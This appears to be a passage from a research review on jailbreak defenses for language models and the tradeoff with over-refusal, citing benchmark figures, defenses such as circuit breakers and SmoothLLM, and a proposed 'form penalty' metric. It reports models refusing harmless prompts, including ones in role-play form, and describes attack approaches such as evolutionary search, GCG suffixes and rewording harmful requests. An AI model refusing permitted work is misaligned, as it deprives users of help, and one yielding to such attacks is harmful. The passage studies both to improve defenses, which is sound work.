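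Most of the jailbreak defenses tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-70B made the models refuse more toxic prompts and more harmless ones. Adding example conversations to the prompt produced the most refusals of both. SmoothLLM, which compares a model's answers to several slightly altered copies of a prompt, had only a small effect on either.

Xu and colleagues found that a safety reminder in the system prompt reduced ASR on Llama-3-8B by about 91%, averaged over the 13 attacks, with little or no loss of accuracy on logic and mathematics. But those tasks rarely involve anything a safety reminder might lead a model to refuse. The results on OR-Bench suggest that a different kind of test would show more over-refusal.

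The reminder's benefit also depended on the model, since it reduced ASR by only about 31% on Mistral-7B. Circuit breakers were more consistent, reducing ASR by an average of about 77% on Llama and 71% on Mistral.

A filter that checks prompts before they reach the model can leave the model's answers to accepted prompts unchanged. Xu and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy with two such filters. Aligner, which uses a second model to rewrite answers, lowered accuracy because it sometimes made correct answers wrong. It also added about 30 seconds of delay, compared with about three seconds or less for each of the other defenses.

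### Reducing over-refusal without losing robustness

Developers have reduced over-refusal in newer models, sometimes with a small loss of safety. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 94.4% of OR-Bench's hard prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 43.8%, while the share of toxic prompts answered rose only from 0.3% to 3.0%. The tradeoff was worse for Meta's 70-billion-parameter models. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, refusals of hard prompts fell from 37.7% to 3.0%, but the share of toxic prompts answered rose from 21.3% to 30.0%.

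Llama-3.1-8B also refused harmless prompts much less often than Llama-3-8B in the 2026 audit (3.67% compared with 11.12%), while harmful compliance stayed below 0.5% for both. But in the default state of the personality-prompt tests, the evolutionary search succeeded 54% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and never against Llama-3-8B, although the probability-guided search did about equally well against both. The newer model may have lost some robustness along with its unnecessary refusals, but Meta changed other things between the two versions.

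Experiments on single models show that robustness can improve without more over-refusal. Guan and colleagues' filtered answer pairs made Llama-3.1-8B more robust without raising its over-refusal rate, though they did raise the rate of a small Qwen model. Kim and colleagues got their best balance from reinforcement learning with written reasoning, using rewards that covered both goals. These results are promising, but Guan and colleagues' result concerns a ready-made jailbreak, and Kim and colleagues' model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

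Röttger and colleagues suggest training on contrasting examples to reduce lexical overfitting. A dataset could pair a harmful question about killing a person with a harmless one about killing a process, so that the word "kill" no longer predicts whether the model should refuse. In the toy model above, this would separate the scores more clearly instead of lowering the threshold. Such training might therefore help with both over-refusal and attacks that avoid obvious wording, but Röttger and colleagues did not test it.

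### Refusing the form of a prompt

A model can also learn to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. Maple and colleagues give this as one possible reason for the negative resilience gaps in the MLCommons benchmark.

The benchmark can't confirm this because it puts only harmful requests into the jailbreak formats. Researchers could put harmless requests into the same formats and calculate:

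form penalty = refusal rate for disguised harmless requests − refusal rate for plain harmless requests

Suppose a model refuses 3% of harmless requests when users ask plainly and 60% when the same requests come in a role-play template, a form penalty of 57 points. If its unsafe responses fell from 10% without an attack to 5% with the template, the model would appear to have excellent resistance while refusing most role-play, including a user's request for help with a story.

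Small differences in ordinary wording can also change whether a model refuses. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) tested models on about 10,000 prompts, made by rewording 2,000 borderline prompts in several ways. Some models answered one version and refused another with nearly the same meaning. Models that refused more often weren't always less consistent, so a refusal rate doesn't show how much a model's decisions depend on wording.

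Some of the inconsistency may come from the test. Anonto and colleagues required a similarity score of only 0.60 between a prompt and its rewordings, which may be too low to ensure that they share the same intent. They also kept prompts that automated safety checks had given middling risk scores, so some may not be harmless. Finally, they gave every model a safety instruction, which could have increased refusals.

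If a model's refusals depend this much on wording, an attacker may be able to find a wording of a harmful request that the model answers. Anonto and colleagues tested only prompts meant to be harmless, so their results don't show whether less consistent models are easier to attack.

How much helpfulness a model loses by refusing prompts for their form depends on which forms it rejects. People rarely add a long string of meaningless tokens to an ordinary question, so refusing every prompt that contains one would inconvenience few users and could stop many GCG suffixes. But role-play, translation and structured data are common, and a model that refused all of them would be much less useful.
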